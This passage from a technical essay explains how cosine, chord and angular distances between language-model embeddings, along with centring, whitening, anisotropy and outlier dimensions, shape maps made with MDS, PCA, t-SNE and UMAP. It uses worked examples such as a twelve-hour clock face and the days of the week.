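For a large number of points n, the eigenvalues approach n, −n/4, n/9, −n/16 and so on, each occurring twice. Kassab found this limit from evenly spaced points, and Lim and Mémoli (2022), in *Classical Multidimensional Scaling on Metric Measure Spaces*, obtained the same series for the whole circle by way of this integral. With only twelve points, some high waves take the same values as low ones at every hour, which makes the eigenvalues somewhat larger in size:

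| | Non-zero eigenvalues | Neighbouring hours: in the table, on the map | Opposite hours: in the table, on the map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chord distance | 6 (twice) | 0.52, 0.52 | 2, 2 |
| Cosine distance | 6, −1.5 (each twice) | 0.13, 0.52 | 2, 2 |
| Angle | 12.28, −3.29, 1.64, −1.10, 0.88 (each twice), −0.82 (once) | 0.52, 0.74 | 3.14, 2.86 |

A two-dimensional map uses only the two largest eigenvalues. In all three cases their eigenvectors are the first cosine and sine, so the map is a perfect circle. The chord and cosine-distance maps also have the same radius, which makes them identical, although the cosine-distance map places neighbouring hours almost four times as far apart as their actual cosine distance. The angle map is 43% larger, but the difference isn't visible on a plot without units.

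The difference shows up in the stress as well as in the eigenvalues. If we compare the perfect circle with each table, choosing the best unit each time, Kruskal's stress is 0 for the chord, 0.13 for the angle and 0.20 for cosine distance. By Kruskal's standards 0.20 is poor, even though the circle is exactly the right answer.

In three dimensions, the ring on the angle map rises and falls three times on its way round, because the third and fourth axes carry the wave with k = 3. This ripple comes entirely from the choice of distance, since the twelve vectors lie in a plane. Lim and Mémoli proved that if we keep every dimension with a positive eigenvalue, the distance on the map is √(π × angle) instead of the angle. Neighbouring hours are then 1.28 apart instead of 0.52, while opposite hours are correct at 3.14. The same formula holds for spheres of any dimension.

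### Short arcs

The clock face spreads its vectors in every direction. On a short arc, the chord and the angle are nearly equal, differing by about 1% at 30 degrees. Cosine distance behaves differently, because for small angles

1 − cos θ ≈ θ²/2

Classical MDS squares every entry in its table, so with cosine distance it squares something that is already a square.

Three vectors at 0, 10 and 30 degrees have cosine distances of 0.015 between the first two, 0.060 between the last two and 0.134 from end to end. The second angular gap is twice the first, but its cosine distance is about four times as large, so cosine distance shrinks small gaps relative to large ones. Three points on a line cannot have these distances, because the two gaps add up to only 56% of the end-to-end distance.

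The map can't match all the distances exactly, and the result depends on the version of MDS. On a line, classical MDS makes the second gap 1.4 times the first, which is too even. Metric MDS makes it 2.3 times the first, which is slightly too uneven. With chord distances, both versions give a ratio close to the correct value of 2. Claims about spacing, such as that a model places recent years farther apart than earlier ones, should therefore not rest on a map made from 1 − cos θ.

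### Why ranks are unaffected

Cosine distance and chord distance both increase with the angle between two vectors, so all three measures rank any set of pairs in the same order. Van Dongen and Enright call this ordinal equivalence. Non-metric MDS therefore produces the same map from all three.

The same reasoning applies to other statistics based on ranks. *Probing the Geometry of Color Representations in Multilingual Language Models* (Loyola, Marrese-Taylor and Hoyos-Idrobo, 2026) compares distances between colour descriptions in six models with distances in CIELAB, a colour space built to approximate human perception. One of its measures is a rank correlation, which would be the same for cosine distance, chord distance or angle. Another measure first applies the bell-shaped function exp(−d²/2σ²) to each distance, so its value depends on which of the three is used.

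Some distances derived from cosines do change the order. Van Dongen and Enright also describe √(1 − cos² θ), which treats opposite vectors as identical. This can be useful when the strength of a correlation matters but its sign doesn't. On the clock face, this distance puts twelve o'clock on top of six o'clock, and the map becomes a perfect ring of six points with two hours at each.

### What disappears with length

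All three distances ignore the lengths of the vectors, which can erase a whole dimension of the data. If the vectors lie in a plane through the origin, scaling them to length one puts them on a circle. Suppose nine items form a three-by-three square grid with the middle item at the origin. The eight outer items point in eight evenly spaced directions, so their chord distances produce a ring. The corners and the midpoints of the sides are now equally far from the centre, and the map no longer shows a grid. The middle item has length zero, so its cosine with any other item is undefined.

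Cosine distance ignores the length of a vector, and how much this matters depends on what length means in a particular model. *Magnitude Matters* (2025) says that length can reflect sentence length or word frequency, which many researchers are happy to discard, but that it might also encode how specific a meaning is. *Directional Statistics on Circles and Spheres* (2026) adds confidence as another possibility. *When Does Embedding Magnitude Matter?* (2026) reports experiments on search models trained to score documents by the dot product, which depends on both length and direction. Two of the models, Contriever and RetroMAE, stored information in both. A third, E5, used length alone when it had no layer to normalise its vectors. Its directions became essentially random, so a cosine map of that version would show only noise.

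### Moving the origin

Shifting all the vectors by the same amount changes their cosines but not their straight-line distances. The idealised weekday ring kept its shape on the map because the shift was at right angles to it, but a shift in the plane of the ring can destroy that shape. If all twelve points on the clock face move three units in the direction of three o'clock, three o'clock lands at (4, 0) and nine o'clock at (2, 0). These two points lie in the same direction from the origin, so their cosine distance is zero. The whole clock now fits into an arc of 39 degrees as seen from the origin, and a cosine map folds the ring almost flat. A PCA of the unscaled vectors would still show a perfect circle.

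Subtracting the mean of the twelve vectors restores the ring only if it is done before scaling them to length one. Classical MDS and PCA also subtract a mean, but only after the scaling, when three and nine o'clock already coincide. Using Pearson correlations instead of cosines removes a common shift only if the shift is the same in every entry, because a Pearson correlation is a cosine computed after subtracting from each vector the average of its own entries.

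Centring also makes each cosine depend on the other items in the set. If there are only two vectors, subtracting their mean leaves them pointing in opposite directions, with a cosine of −1, however similar they were. For seven weekdays with centred vectors of equal length, the cosines between different days must average −1/6. Subtracting the mean of a large body of text would give other values for the same days, and subtracting the mean over the seven weekdays in one passage, as Gupta and colleagues did, would give different values again.

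*Embedding Cosine Measures Text Length Before It Measures Homogenization* (2026) shows how much the choice of origin can affect a real result. With DeBERTa, a language model from Microsoft, random pairs of online comments have an average cosine of 0.879 when both comments are under 15 words and 0.970 when both are over 120. Cosine therefore still varies with the length of the text, even though it ignores the length of the vectors. After subtracting the mean embedding of all the comments, similarity was highest for the shortest and longest texts and lower in between.

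### What a paper needs to report

To reproduce a map, a reader needs the distance formula, because "cosine distance" can refer to more than one. The reader also needs to know whether the researchers subtracted a mean, which vectors they averaged to get it, and whether they subtracted it before or after scaling the vectors to unit length. These details matter as much as the model, layer, token and method of averaging.

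Loyola and colleagues provide many of these details. They write out 1 − cos θ as a formula, name the six models, use every layer and average over all the tokens in a description. They also centre their similarity tables, but this differs from centring the vectors because the cosines already depend on the origin.

For the scaling step, a paper should state the version of MDS, the number of dimensions, the starting layout if the method is iterative, and any correction for negative eigenvalues. For a map of the weekdays, one sentence could describe the whole procedure: "We averaged the layer-28 activations of Llama 3.1 8B at the last token over seven questions per day, subtracted the mean of the seven days, scaled each vector to length one, and applied classical MDS to the chord distances in two dimensions." The paper should also list all seven eigenvalues.

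## How training distorts cosines between embeddings

Cosines between embeddings depend partly on the model's training, so a paper can report every step of its procedure and still leave their meaning unclear. Two models that make identical predictions can have different cosines between the same items. Training also tends to give all of a model's vectors a large common component and to concentrate their variation in a few coordinates, and the cosines may then reflect little besides that component and those coordinates.

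### Rescaling that leaves the predictions unchanged

*Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?* (Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus, 2024) bases its argument on recommender systems, which learn a vector for every user and every film and predict a user's interest in a film from the dot product of their vectors.

Suppose two films have the vectors (1, 1) and (1, −1), so their cosine is 0. A user at (2, 1) gives them scores of 3 and 1. Now suppose we triple the first coordinate of every film and divide the first coordinate of every user by three. The films are now at (3, 1) and (3, −1), and the user is at (2/3, 1). The scores are still 3 and 1, but the cosine of the two films is now (9 − 1)/10, or 0.8. With a factor of t instead of three, the cosine is (t² − 1)/(t² + 1), which can be any number between −1 and 1.

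Whether training could end at any of these versions depends on the penalty that developers add to keep the learned numbers small. Steck and colleagues compared two training objectives:

‖X − XABᵀ‖² + λ‖ABᵀ‖²

‖X − XABᵀ‖² + λ(‖XA‖² + ‖B‖²)

The table X records which users watched which films, A and B are the learned tables, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The rows of XA are the user vectors, the rows of B are the film vectors, and ‖·‖² is the sum of the squares of a table's entries.

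In the first objective, A and B appear only as the product ABᵀ. If we divide a column of A by three and multiply the corresponding column of B by three, the product stays the same, so the rescaled matrices are an equally good solution. But rescaling can change the cosine between two films' embeddings, so that cosine depends on which solution training reaches.

The second objective penalises the two tables separately. Suppose the squares of one coordinate add up to a over all users and b over all films. After rescaling by t, that coordinate adds a/t² + t²b to the penalty. This sum is smallest at exactly one positive value of t, so the cosines are unique, but only because the penalty fixes the scale of each coordinate. Steck and colleagues leave open whether this scaling is the best one for measuring similarity.

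Under the first objective, if the vectors have as many coordinates as there are films, one permitted rescaling puts every pair of films at a right angle, so each film is similar only to itself. Steck and colleagues also simulated 20,000 users and 1,000 items in five clusters, using vectors with 50 coordinates. Three reasonable rescalings left the predictions unchanged but produced visibly different tables of cosines.

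On a map, such a rescaling can change the spacing of points without changing their order. If we triple the horizontal axis of the twelve-hour clock face, the gaps between three and two o'clock, two and one, and one and twelve go from 30 degrees each to 11, 19 and 60. The hours stay in order but bunch up near three and nine o'clock.

### How far the argument reaches

Steck and colleagues expect deep networks to have the same problem or a worse one, because developers often apply several kinds of penalty to different layers. They did not test this.

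In many language models, the argument applies exactly at one point, after the last layer. There the model normalises the activation, multiplies each coordinate by a learned factor, and takes the dot product with one vector for every token in its vocabulary. Doubling one of those factors and halving the matching coordinate in all the token vectors changes no prediction, but it changes the cosines between the multiplied activations. Activations in earlier layers can't be rescaled as freely, because the model divides them by their overall size before using them, and stretching one coordinate would change that size.

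A trained model's embeddings are a fixed set of vectors, so a ring in their cosines is a real property of those vectors. Steck and colleagues' argument implies only that the cosines cannot be inferred from the model's behaviour alone. Finding the same spacing in several independently trained models would be reassuring, because an accidental scaling is unlikely to recur in all of them.

Bouhsine (2026), in *In Defense of Cosine Similarity*, replies that the mistake is to train on dot products and then measure cosines. Some models, including CLIP and many sentence-embedding models, scale every vector to length one inside the training objective. Stretching a coordinate then generally changes the objective, so coordinates can no longer be stretched freely. Scaling the vectors only after training doesn't help, because the stretch has already changed their directions.

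The two films show a gap in Bouhsine's proof. Scaled to length one, the films' vectors are (0.71, 0.71) and (0.71, −0.71). Multiplying the first coordinate by 1.34 and the second by 0.45 gives (0.95, 0.32) and (0.95, −0.32). These still have length one, but their cosine has risen from 0 to 0.8. When many item vectors point in varied directions, no such rescaling keeps every length at one, so his conclusion usually holds.

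Even when training determines cosines uniquely, they may not measure similarity in meaning well. CLIP's training compares images with captions but never captions with each other, so it affects the distances in a map of captions only indirectly.

### A shared offset

A model's vectors are anisotropic when they concentrate in a few directions. In *How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?*, Ethayarajh (2019) measured anisotropy as the average cosine between randomly chosen words, which would be 0 if the vectors pointed evenly in all directions. In GPT-2, the average was about 0.6 in layers 2 to 8 and close to 1 in the last layer. *Calibrating WEAT Against Anisotropy* (2026) reported average cosines of 0.997 for GPT-2 and 0.821 for BERT, but only 0.059 for word2vec.

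A common offset is enough to produce such numbers. When the idealised weekday ring gained one of length 3 at right angles to it, every dot product rose by 9 and every squared length became 10, so a pair at an angle θ then had the cosine

(9 + cos θ)/10

which always lies between 0.8 and 1. The map nevertheless kept its shape, so a high average cosine is no proof that a map is wrong.

The offset distorts the map unless it is perpendicular to the shape. When the offset is large, the chord distance between two items is nearly proportional to the straight-line distance between the parts of their vectors perpendicular to the offset. The map then shows the items as if projected along the offset. A ring whose plane is at 45 degrees to a large offset becomes an ellipse 0.71 times as high as it is wide, and a ring whose plane contains the offset folds flat, like the shifted clock face. Training does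 not produce offsets in random directions. If it did, an offset in 768 dimensions would have only about 5% of its length in the plane of a given ring and would distort the map very little.

Adding a shared offset also makes cosine distances depend on the vectors' original lengths, which cosine would otherwise ignore. For example, cosine distances turned the three-by-three grid into a ring, but they reproduce the grid almost perfectly if all its points share an offset of 3 at right angles to it. Two models can therefore produce different cosine maps because one has a larger offset, even if their items are arranged identically.

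Extreme offsets also cause numerical errors. *Lost in State Space* (2026) reports an average cosine of 0.9999 between the internal states of Mamba-130M, a small non-transformer language model. Two states with that cosine are 0.8 degrees apart, compared with 8 degrees at a cosine of 0.99. In 16-bit half precision, 0.9999 rounds to 1, so the computed cosine distance is 0.

### Outlier dimensions and massive activations

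A cosine is a sum with one term for each coordinate, so we can see which coordinates contribute most. *Revisiting Cosine Similarity via Normalized ICA-transformed Embeddings* (Yamagiwa, Oyama and Shimodaira, 2024) does this for word vectors after rotating them onto interpretable axes. The cosine of "ultraviolet" and "light" was 0.485, and 0.296 of it came from a single axis for words about the spectrum.

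The largest contribution to the cosine between a language model's raw embeddings often has nothing to do with meaning. Timkey and van Schijndel (2021), in *All Bark and No Bite*, found that one of the 768 coordinates in two late layers of XLNet, another early language model, contributed more than 99% of the average cosine between random words. Many of these coordinates, which they called rogue dimensions, responded strongly to full stops or to the first position in a text.

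A large coordinate that is constant across embeddings acts as an offset, so the differences between pairs come from the other coordinates. A coordinate that varies a lot determines which pairs look similar. To distinguish the two cases, Timkey and van Schijndel deleted the top coordinates and checked how well the new cosines predicted the old ones. The new cosines explained only 5% of the variance in the old ones after they deleted one coordinate from layer 11 of BERT, and 23% after they deleted three from the last layer of GPT-2, compared with 99% for word2vec. A map from one of those late layers could therefore be a plot of one to three coordinates.

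Timkey and van Schijndel found that the coordinates that dominated the cosine in GPT-2 and XLNet had little influence on the models' predictions. Macocco, Graichen and colleagues (2025), in *Outlier dimensions favor frequent tokens in language models*, found a clearer function for outlier coordinates in the last layers of newer models. In each of eight models, they found between 4 and 38 coordinates with extreme values on at least half of all inputs. Setting these to zero cut the next-word accuracy of a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model from 49.9% to 32.2%, but barely affected OPT-13B. In most of the models, these coordinates raised the probability of common tokens such as "the", which helps predict text but doesn't show how the model arranges the days of the week.

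Massive activations are even larger values that occur only at particular tokens, usually the first. Mao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models*, examined six models from four families and traced the effect to a single input channel of one feed-forward block. Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs*, proved that one such token gives the table of activations for the whole text a dominant direction. If M is the squared length of that token's vector and R is the sum of the squared lengths of the other tokens' vectors, the direction of that token's vector accounts for at least M/(M + R) of the table's sum of squares. If the first token's vector is 100 times as long as each of 99 others, its direction accounts for at least 99%.

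A very long first-token vector distorts the cosine between two texts when each text is represented by the average of its token vectors. Suppose a text has 30 tokens, and the first token's vector is 1,000 times as long as each of the others. The average then points within 1.7 degrees of the first token's direction. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) found that this direction stays nearly the same whatever the input, so the averages of two unrelated texts like this would have a cosine above 0.998. Leaving the first token out of the average avoids the problem. The cosine between two ordinary tokens is unaffected, since it uses only their own vectors.

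### Nineteen metrics on nineteen encoders

If a few coordinates dominate the cosine, another measure might do better. In *Anisotropy Decides Cosine vs. Rank Metrics for Text Embeddings*, Parupudi (2026) tested nineteen measures on nineteen encoders, from small sentence-embedding models to language models with seven billion parameters. Seven datasets supplied pairs of sentences with labels for similarity, paraphrase or logical entailment. Each measure's score was the rank correlation between its values and the labels.

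Parupudi called an encoder crowded if a single coordinate accounted for more than 1% of the total variance. Nine encoders were crowded, and the other ten were well spread.

| Average over encoders and datasets | Well spread | Crowded |
|---|---|---|
| Score of cosine | 0.602 | 0.324 |
| Gain from the best alternative | 0.001 | 0.055 |
| Change in cosine's score after removing ten top components | −0.014 | +0.093 |

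On the well-spread encoders, no other measure beat cosine by a useful margin. On the crowded ones, the best alternative gave a relative improvement of about 19%. One measure gave most of that gain, scoring 0.053 above cosine. It replaces each number in a vector with its rank within that vector and then correlates the ranks, so the largest coordinate counts only as the highest rank, however large it is. The crowded encoders still scored far below the well-spread ones, so changing the measure is no substitute for using a better encoder.

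Across the nineteen encoders, the share of variance in the largest coordinate had a rank correlation of 0.86 with the gain. To test whether the dominant directions caused the problem, Parupudi removed the top ten principal components from the crowded encoders, and the advantage of the alternatives fell by 87%. Removing ten random directions reduced it by only 10%. This is good evidence that the dominant directions caused the problem, although the top components may contain more than the distortion.

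The average cosine between random pairs was a poorer guide to how well cosine worked. It was higher for E5-large (0.696), where cosine worked well, than for Qwen2.5-7B (0.572), where the alternatives to cosine gained 0.067. This is consistent with the difference between an offset and a dominant coordinate that varies. Training on cosine did not prevent crowding in E5-Mistral.

Parupudi scored pairs of short, mostly English sentences and did not draw maps, so the size of the gain may not carry over to MDS. Ranking the coordinates also differs from non-metric MDS, which ranks the distances between items and so reproduces any wrong order that a rogue dimension has caused. To compare ranked coordinates, a researcher can use √(1 − ρ) as the distance in classical MDS, where ρ is the rank correlation. This distance is proportional to a chord distance between rank vectors, so it causes no negative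 eigenvalues.

### Word frequency and text length

BERT's cosines tend to understate how similar in meaning two uses of a common word are. Zhou, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2022), in *Problems with Cosine as a Measure of Embedding Similarity*, compared the cosines with human judgements of whether a word had the same meaning in two sentences. In the tenth of examples with the most frequent words, people judged 54% to have the same meaning, but a cosine threshold tuned on the training examples classified only 25% that way. Cosines fell as word frequency rose, even when the researchers controlled for the number of senses a word has.

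They suggest that a frequent word's vectors spread over a larger region. For 39,621 words, they measured the smallest ball that contained ten occurrences of each word, and the ball's radius correlated at 0.62 with the logarithm of the word's frequency. Adding frequency to a model that predicts human ratings from cosine raised the explained variance only from 44.3% to 44.6%. Averaging a word's vectors over many sentences, as people usually do when making these maps, should reduce the effect of frequency further because it cancels much of the scatter.

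Later work has mostly studied word frequency in other ways. *Solving Cosine Similarity Underestimation between High Frequency Words by L2 Norm Discounting* (2023) proposes reducing the vector lengths in the cosine formula by an amount that depends on frequency. Macocco and colleagues' outlier coordinates also favour common words, but as predictions rather than inputs, so the finding is related but does not replicate the earlier one.

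Word frequency can show up as an axis of a map. *Low Anisotropy Sense Retrofitting (LASeR)* (2021) found it in the top two principal components of BERT and XLNet, though not in those of GPT-2. If one axis of a map of animals runs from "dog" to "axolotl", it may show only how often people write about each animal. Colouring the points by frequency is an easy way to check this.

Text length affects cosines too, as the short and long online comments showed. *Embedding Cosine Measures Text Length Before It Measures Homogenization* also reports an experiment that held the content fixed by cutting the same 20,000 comments to different lengths. With DeBERTa, their average cosine rose from 0.904 at ten words to 0.968 at 150. With BGE, a model trained for sentence similarity, it rose from 0.452 to 0.612, and with a third model, mpnet, it hardly changed. Prompts for different concepts should therefore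 have about the same length.

### Corrections and what they can erase

Researchers commonly apply four corrections to the vectors before computing cosines. Each can remove a distortion, but it can also remove the shape they are looking for.

Centring removes a shared offset, but it does not remove a coordinate that varies strongly. Timkey and van Schijndel found that centring helped in most models but not in the final layers of GPT-2 and XLNet.

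Scaling the centred vectors to length one is the dangerous step, because it puts two items that are close to the mean but on opposite sides of it at opposite ends of the map. *Embedding Cosine Measures Text Length Before It Measures Homogenization* shows this with short stories from an earlier experiment. Writers who had seen one AI-generated idea wrote stories that were more alike than those of unaided writers, and the raw cosines showed this with all three encoders. After centring and rescaling, all three showed the opposite, because the AI-assisted stories were closer to the overall mean and rescaling enlarged the small differences between them. Distances from each group's own centre, without rescaling, recovered the original effect.

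Standardising centres the vectors and then divides each coordinate by its standard deviation, which shrinks straight-line distances along coordinates that vary a lot and stretches them along those that vary little. Tripling a coordinate also triples its standard deviation, so standardising cancels any rescaling of the kind Steck and colleagues describe. In Timkey and van Schijndel's comparison, standardising brought cosines closest to human similarity ratings, except in BERT's early layers. Because it rescales each coordinate separately, it does not correct for a dominant direction spread evenly over all of them. It can also hide a real difference that lies in a single coordinate.

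Another correction removes the top principal components, usually after centring. The squared distance between two items falls by the square of their difference along each removed direction. The result depends on how many components the researcher removes. Parupudi's well-spread encoders lost accuracy because their top components carried useful information. If a researcher computes the components from the seven weekdays alone, the first two may well capture the ring, and removing them would delete it.

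Whitening goes furthest. As *On Representation Redundancy in Large-Scale Instruction Tuning Data Selection* (2026) sets out, it subtracts the mean, finds the eigenvectors U and eigenvalues Λ of the covariance table, and multiplies the vectors by

W = UΛ^(−1/2)

Every direction then has the same variance. The squared distance between two items becomes the sum over all directions k of (difference along direction k)²/λₖ, so directions that originally varied little count as much as those that varied a lot, even if the small variation is only noise.

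Whitening the seven weekday embeddings with their own covariance destroys the map. Seven points in general position span six dimensions, and once all six have equal variance, every pair of days is equally far apart. This resembles the rescaling that made every film similar only to itself. When the points span fewer dimensions, whitening distorts the shape instead. For example, if five points lie on a shallow arc ten times as wide as it is high, whitening reduces that ratio to 1.2, and a nearly straight sequence looks strongly curved.

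A larger sample of text avoids the first problem but does not guarantee a better map. *Calibrating WEAT Against Anisotropy* reports that whitening lowered GPT-2's average cosine from 0.997 to 0.001, which shows only that the vectors now point in all directions. *Whitening Not Recommended for Classification Tasks in LLMs* (2024) found that whitening spread LLaMA 2's embeddings almost perfectly evenly across directions but did not necessarily make them work better. *Semantic Structure in Large Language Model Embeddings* (2025) found that whitening made embeddings match human ratings of words on 28 scales less closely. Some of those scales are correlated in people's ratings as well as in the embeddings, so whitening removed real structure when it made the directions independent.

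For a handful of concepts, it is safest to start by applying classical MDS to the Euclidean distances, because a shared offset doesn't change them. The researcher can then check how much of each map axis comes from the embedding coordinate that contributes most to it. If one coordinate supplies most of an axis, the researcher can standardise the embeddings, using means and standard deviations from a broad sample of text, to see whether the shape remains when that coordinate no longer dominates.

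## What a two-dimensional picture keeps and loses

Whitening can leave every pair of weekdays equally far apart, which is the hardest case for a two-dimensional map. Three equidistant points form a triangle, but four form a tetrahedron, which needs three dimensions, and twelve points need eleven. MDS will still place all twelve in two dimensions, where some pairs will look closer than others even though the original distances are equal.

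### Twelve items at equal distances

If every squared distance between two different items is c, double centring gives

B = (c/2) H

H subtracts the mean, so it leaves any column that sums to zero unchanged. Every such column is an eigenvector of B with eigenvalue c/2. With n items, B therefore has n − 1 equal eigenvalues and one zero eigenvalue. For twelve items, the two axes of a flat map hold 2/11, or 18%, of the variation (the sum of squared coordinates over all axes). A typical distance on the map is only 43% of the real one.

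Because the eleven eigenvalues are equal, no pair of axes fits the data better than any other, and rounding errors or tiny differences between the distances determine the layout of the map. In *The specious art of single-cell genomics*, Chari and Pachter (2023) compare PCA of equidistant points to a random projection and warn that PCA then produces apparent structure and outliers. If the twelve items are months, a few will land beside their calendar neighbours by luck, and a reader who expects calendar order will notice those first.

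### Why embeddings drift towards equal distances

In three dimensions, the cosines between random directions are spread evenly from −1 to 1. In D dimensions, a cosine is a sum of D small terms that mostly cancel, and its standard deviation is 1/√D. With 3,072 independent coordinates, that is 0.018, so about 95% of cosine distances fall between 0.96 and 1.04.

Real embeddings vary much more in some directions than in others, so they behave as if they had fewer coordinates. The participation ratio measures how many:

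PR = (λ₁ + λ₂ + …)² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + …)

where the λ's are the eigenvalues of the covariance table or, equivalently, of B. If D eigenvalues are equal and the rest are zero, PR is D. For centred vectors with normally distributed variation, the standard deviation of the cosine is roughly 1/√PR. At a PR of 50 it is 0.14, which leaves far more contrast between pairs than 0.018 does.

Noise also makes distances more equal. Suppose we add an independent random vector of length one, spread over thousands of coordinates, to each of the twelve vectors on the clock face. These random vectors are nearly at right angles to one another and to the plane of the clock, so by Pythagoras's theorem they add about 2 to every squared distance. Adding a constant to all the squared distances adds half of it to each of the n − 1 eigenvalues and doesn't change the eigenvectors. The eigenvalues change from 6, 6 and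 nine zeros to 7, 7 and nine ones. The classical map is still a perfect ring, but its share of the variation drops from 100% to 14/23, or 61%. Averaging ten prompts per item would cut the squared length of the noise to a tenth and raise the share to 93%.

Two dimensions usually hold much less when the items are many and varied. In *Low-dimensional embeddings of high-dimensional data*, De Bodt, Diaz-Papkovich and colleagues (2025) mapped 485,900 paragraphs from the Simple English Wikipedia, each with an embedding of 768 numbers. The first two principal components held 6.6% of the variance. PCA and metric MDS both produced a blur, and De Bodt and colleagues attribute the MDS result to distances that were nearly all alike.

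### Judging the number of dimensions

The share of variance in two axes is easier to interpret against a baseline. Twelve equally distant items would give 18%. For the Wikipedia paragraphs, 768 equal directions would give 0.26%, so the observed 6.6% is 25 times the baseline, even though the map is a blur. Two axes can also show real structure when their share is small. De Bodt and colleagues mapped 3,450 human genotypes, and the first two principal components held 5.8% of the variance but separated African, European, South Asian and East Asian ancestry. Metric MDS turned the same data into a disc with weakly separated groups.

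The participation ratio summarises the eigenvalues in one number. It is 2 for the clean clock face, 4.9 for the noisy one and 11 for twelve equidistant items. Chun, Canatar and colleagues (2025) note in *Estimating Dimensionality of Neural Representations from Finite Samples* that when the ratio is about *n*, the *n* largest eigenvalues typically hold 70–80% of the variance. For the noisy clock, the five largest hold 74%. But the noisy clock has a two-dimensional shape, so a participation ratio near 5 doesn't mean that the model arranges the hours in five meaningful dimensions.

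The ratio is also biased when the items are a small sample. Chun and colleagues derive an approximation for P items and Q coordinates, when both numbers and the true ratio are large:

1/(measured PR) ≈ 1/P + 1/Q + 1/(true PR)

With 100 items and 3,072 coordinates, a true value of 50 would be estimated at about 33, and a true value of 500 at about 81. The bias arises because the usual calculation multiplies some entries of the data by themselves. Chun and colleagues correct it by averaging only over products of entries from different items and coordinates. The bias matters more for colours or cities, where a researcher picks a few from many, than for the months, because there are only twelve.

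A plot of the eigenvalues from largest to smallest can show more than a single number can. Researchers look for a sharp drop, such as the noisy clock's fall from 7 to 1 after the second eigenvalue. To find out how large a drop chance could produce, they can use parallel analysis. They put the vectors in a table with one row per item, shuffle each column separately and recompute the eigenvalues. After several hundred shuffles, they keep only the real eigenvalues that exceed nearly all the shuffled ones of the same rank.

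Embeddings pass this test too easily, because shuffling each column separately destroys the correlations between coordinates, and almost any set of words has such correlations. A stricter test compares the months with many sets of twelve unrelated words from the same model. If the first two eigenvalues account for as much of the variation in those sets as in the months, the months' share is not evidence of a special shape.

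For metric MDS, the corresponding plot shows stress against the number of dimensions. Twelve equidistant items have a stress of 0.53 when placed evenly on a line, 0.35 on a ring and 0.24 at the corners of an icosahedron, and the stress can reach zero only in eleven dimensions. The fit doesn't suddenly become good at any dimension. By contrast, items that actually lie on a ring fit perfectly in two dimensions when the distances are chord distances.

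### Redrawing the map from new samples

A shape can beat all these baselines and still depend on the particular prompts. A researcher can check this by bootstrapping, which means drawing a new sample of prompts from the old one, allowing repeats, and recomputing the averages and the map. For the weekday averages of Gupta and colleagues, each new sample would contain 20 templates drawn from their 20 sentence templates, with repeats allowed, and the process would be run several hundred times. All seven days should use the same templates in each sample, because much of the scatter they found was a shift shared by all the days. If each day had its own draw, that shift would no longer cancel between days, and the ring would look less stable than it is.

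Resampling the items works less well because an item drawn twice produces two points at the same place. A simpler check is to leave out one item at a time and see whether the others keep their arrangement.

*Convergence in Science, Divergence in Religion* (Chen, 2026) compares how 20 language editions of Wikipedia describe the same 150 concepts, using cosine distances between embeddings of the articles' opening sections. Raw distances partly reflect how well the embedding model aligns two languages. For neutral concepts such as chemical elements and colours, the average distance ranged from 0.107 between Persian and Indonesian to 0.389 between Hindi and Chinese. Chen therefore subtracted each language pair's neutral average from that pair's distances for the other concepts.

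Some of the adjusted distances were negative, so MDS could not use them directly. Chen instead gave each language a profile of 20 numbers, which were its average adjusted distances to each edition. Chen then centred the profiles and applied classical MDS to the straight-line distances between them. For the 30 religious concepts, two dimensions held 68.6% of the variation. Twenty equidistant languages would give 11%, so the map looked promising by that standard.

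However, the map was not stable. Chen resampled the 30 concepts 500 times and compared the distances on each new map with those on the original. The median rank correlation was 0.774, but the lowest 2.5% of the maps had correlations of 0.576 or less. In an earlier check, two close languages were each other's nearest neighbours in only about a third to a half of the draws.

The choice of distance mattered even more. The map's distances had a correlation of 0.47 with those on a map of raw cosine distances, but only 0.29 with those on a map that used the adjusted distances plus a constant to make them non-negative. Chen decided not to draw the map. Comparing the distances on two maps, as Chen did, also avoids having to rotate one map onto the other.

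### What PCA, t-SNE, UMAP and PHATE preserve

A two-dimensional PCA plot keeps the two directions of greatest variance. If the researcher first scales the vectors to length one, the distances between them in the full space depend only on their cosine similarity. The plot can hide differences along the dropped directions. In the genotype data, one group overlapped with others in the two-dimensional plot but separated from them along the third component.

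t-SNE tries to keep each item's neighbours close and pays little attention to everything else. It converts distances into probabilities that one item would pick another as its neighbour. For vectors of length one, the squared chord distance is 2 − 2 cos θ, so the probability that item i picks item j becomes

pⱼ|ᵢ = exp(cos θᵢⱼ / σᵢ²) / Σₖ exp(cos θᵢₖ / σᵢ²)

where the sum runs over all the other items. The program sets each σᵢ so that item i has roughly a chosen number of neighbours, called the perplexity. It averages the probabilities in the two directions and divides by n to get pᵢⱼ. On the map, qᵢⱼ is proportional to 1/(1 + dᵢⱼ²), and the program moves the points to minimise

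Σ pᵢⱼ log(pᵢⱼ / qᵢⱼ)

Adding 0.1 to every cosine leaves the map unchanged because the increase cancels in the fraction. Shrinking all the gaps between cosines by the same factor also leaves it unchanged, because σᵢ² shrinks with them. The map is therefore the same whether the cosines are 0.9 within clusters and 0.1 between them, or 0.501 and 0.5. Bergam, Snoeck and Verma (2025), in *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably*, use this invariance to prove that data arbitrarily close to equidistant can produce any possible t-SNE map. They also altered data on 2,638 blood cells to make the distances nearly equal while keeping their order, and the t-SNE map hardly changed. A wide gap on such a map therefore does not show that the clusters are far apart.

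The same invariance makes t-SNE less sensitive to independent noise, which adds roughly a constant to every squared distance. This helps explain why t-SNE separated topics in the Wikipedia paragraphs that metric MDS blurred together.

t-SNE can also respond badly to a single point. Bergam and colleagues drew 400 points from two clusters in 2,000 dimensions, and t-SNE separated them. After they added one point at the overall mean, the two clusters disappeared from the map, because the new point was the nearest neighbour of most of the others. PCA barely changed. A researcher who adds the average embedding to a t-SNE plot as a reference point could cause the same failure.

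t-SNE is of little use for small sets. With n points, the perplexity can't exceed n − 1, and at that limit all the neighbour probabilities are equal and contain no information about the shape. For the seven weekdays, the perplexity has to be below six, which leaves only a narrow range of usable settings.

UMAP also works from neighbours. It builds a weighted graph that links each item to its nearest neighbours, and, as *Neural manifold analysis of brain circuit dynamics in health and disease* explains, it lays out the points to minimise the cross-entropy between this graph and a similar one for the map:

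−Σ [vᵢⱼ log wᵢⱼ + (1 − vᵢⱼ) log(1 − wᵢⱼ)]

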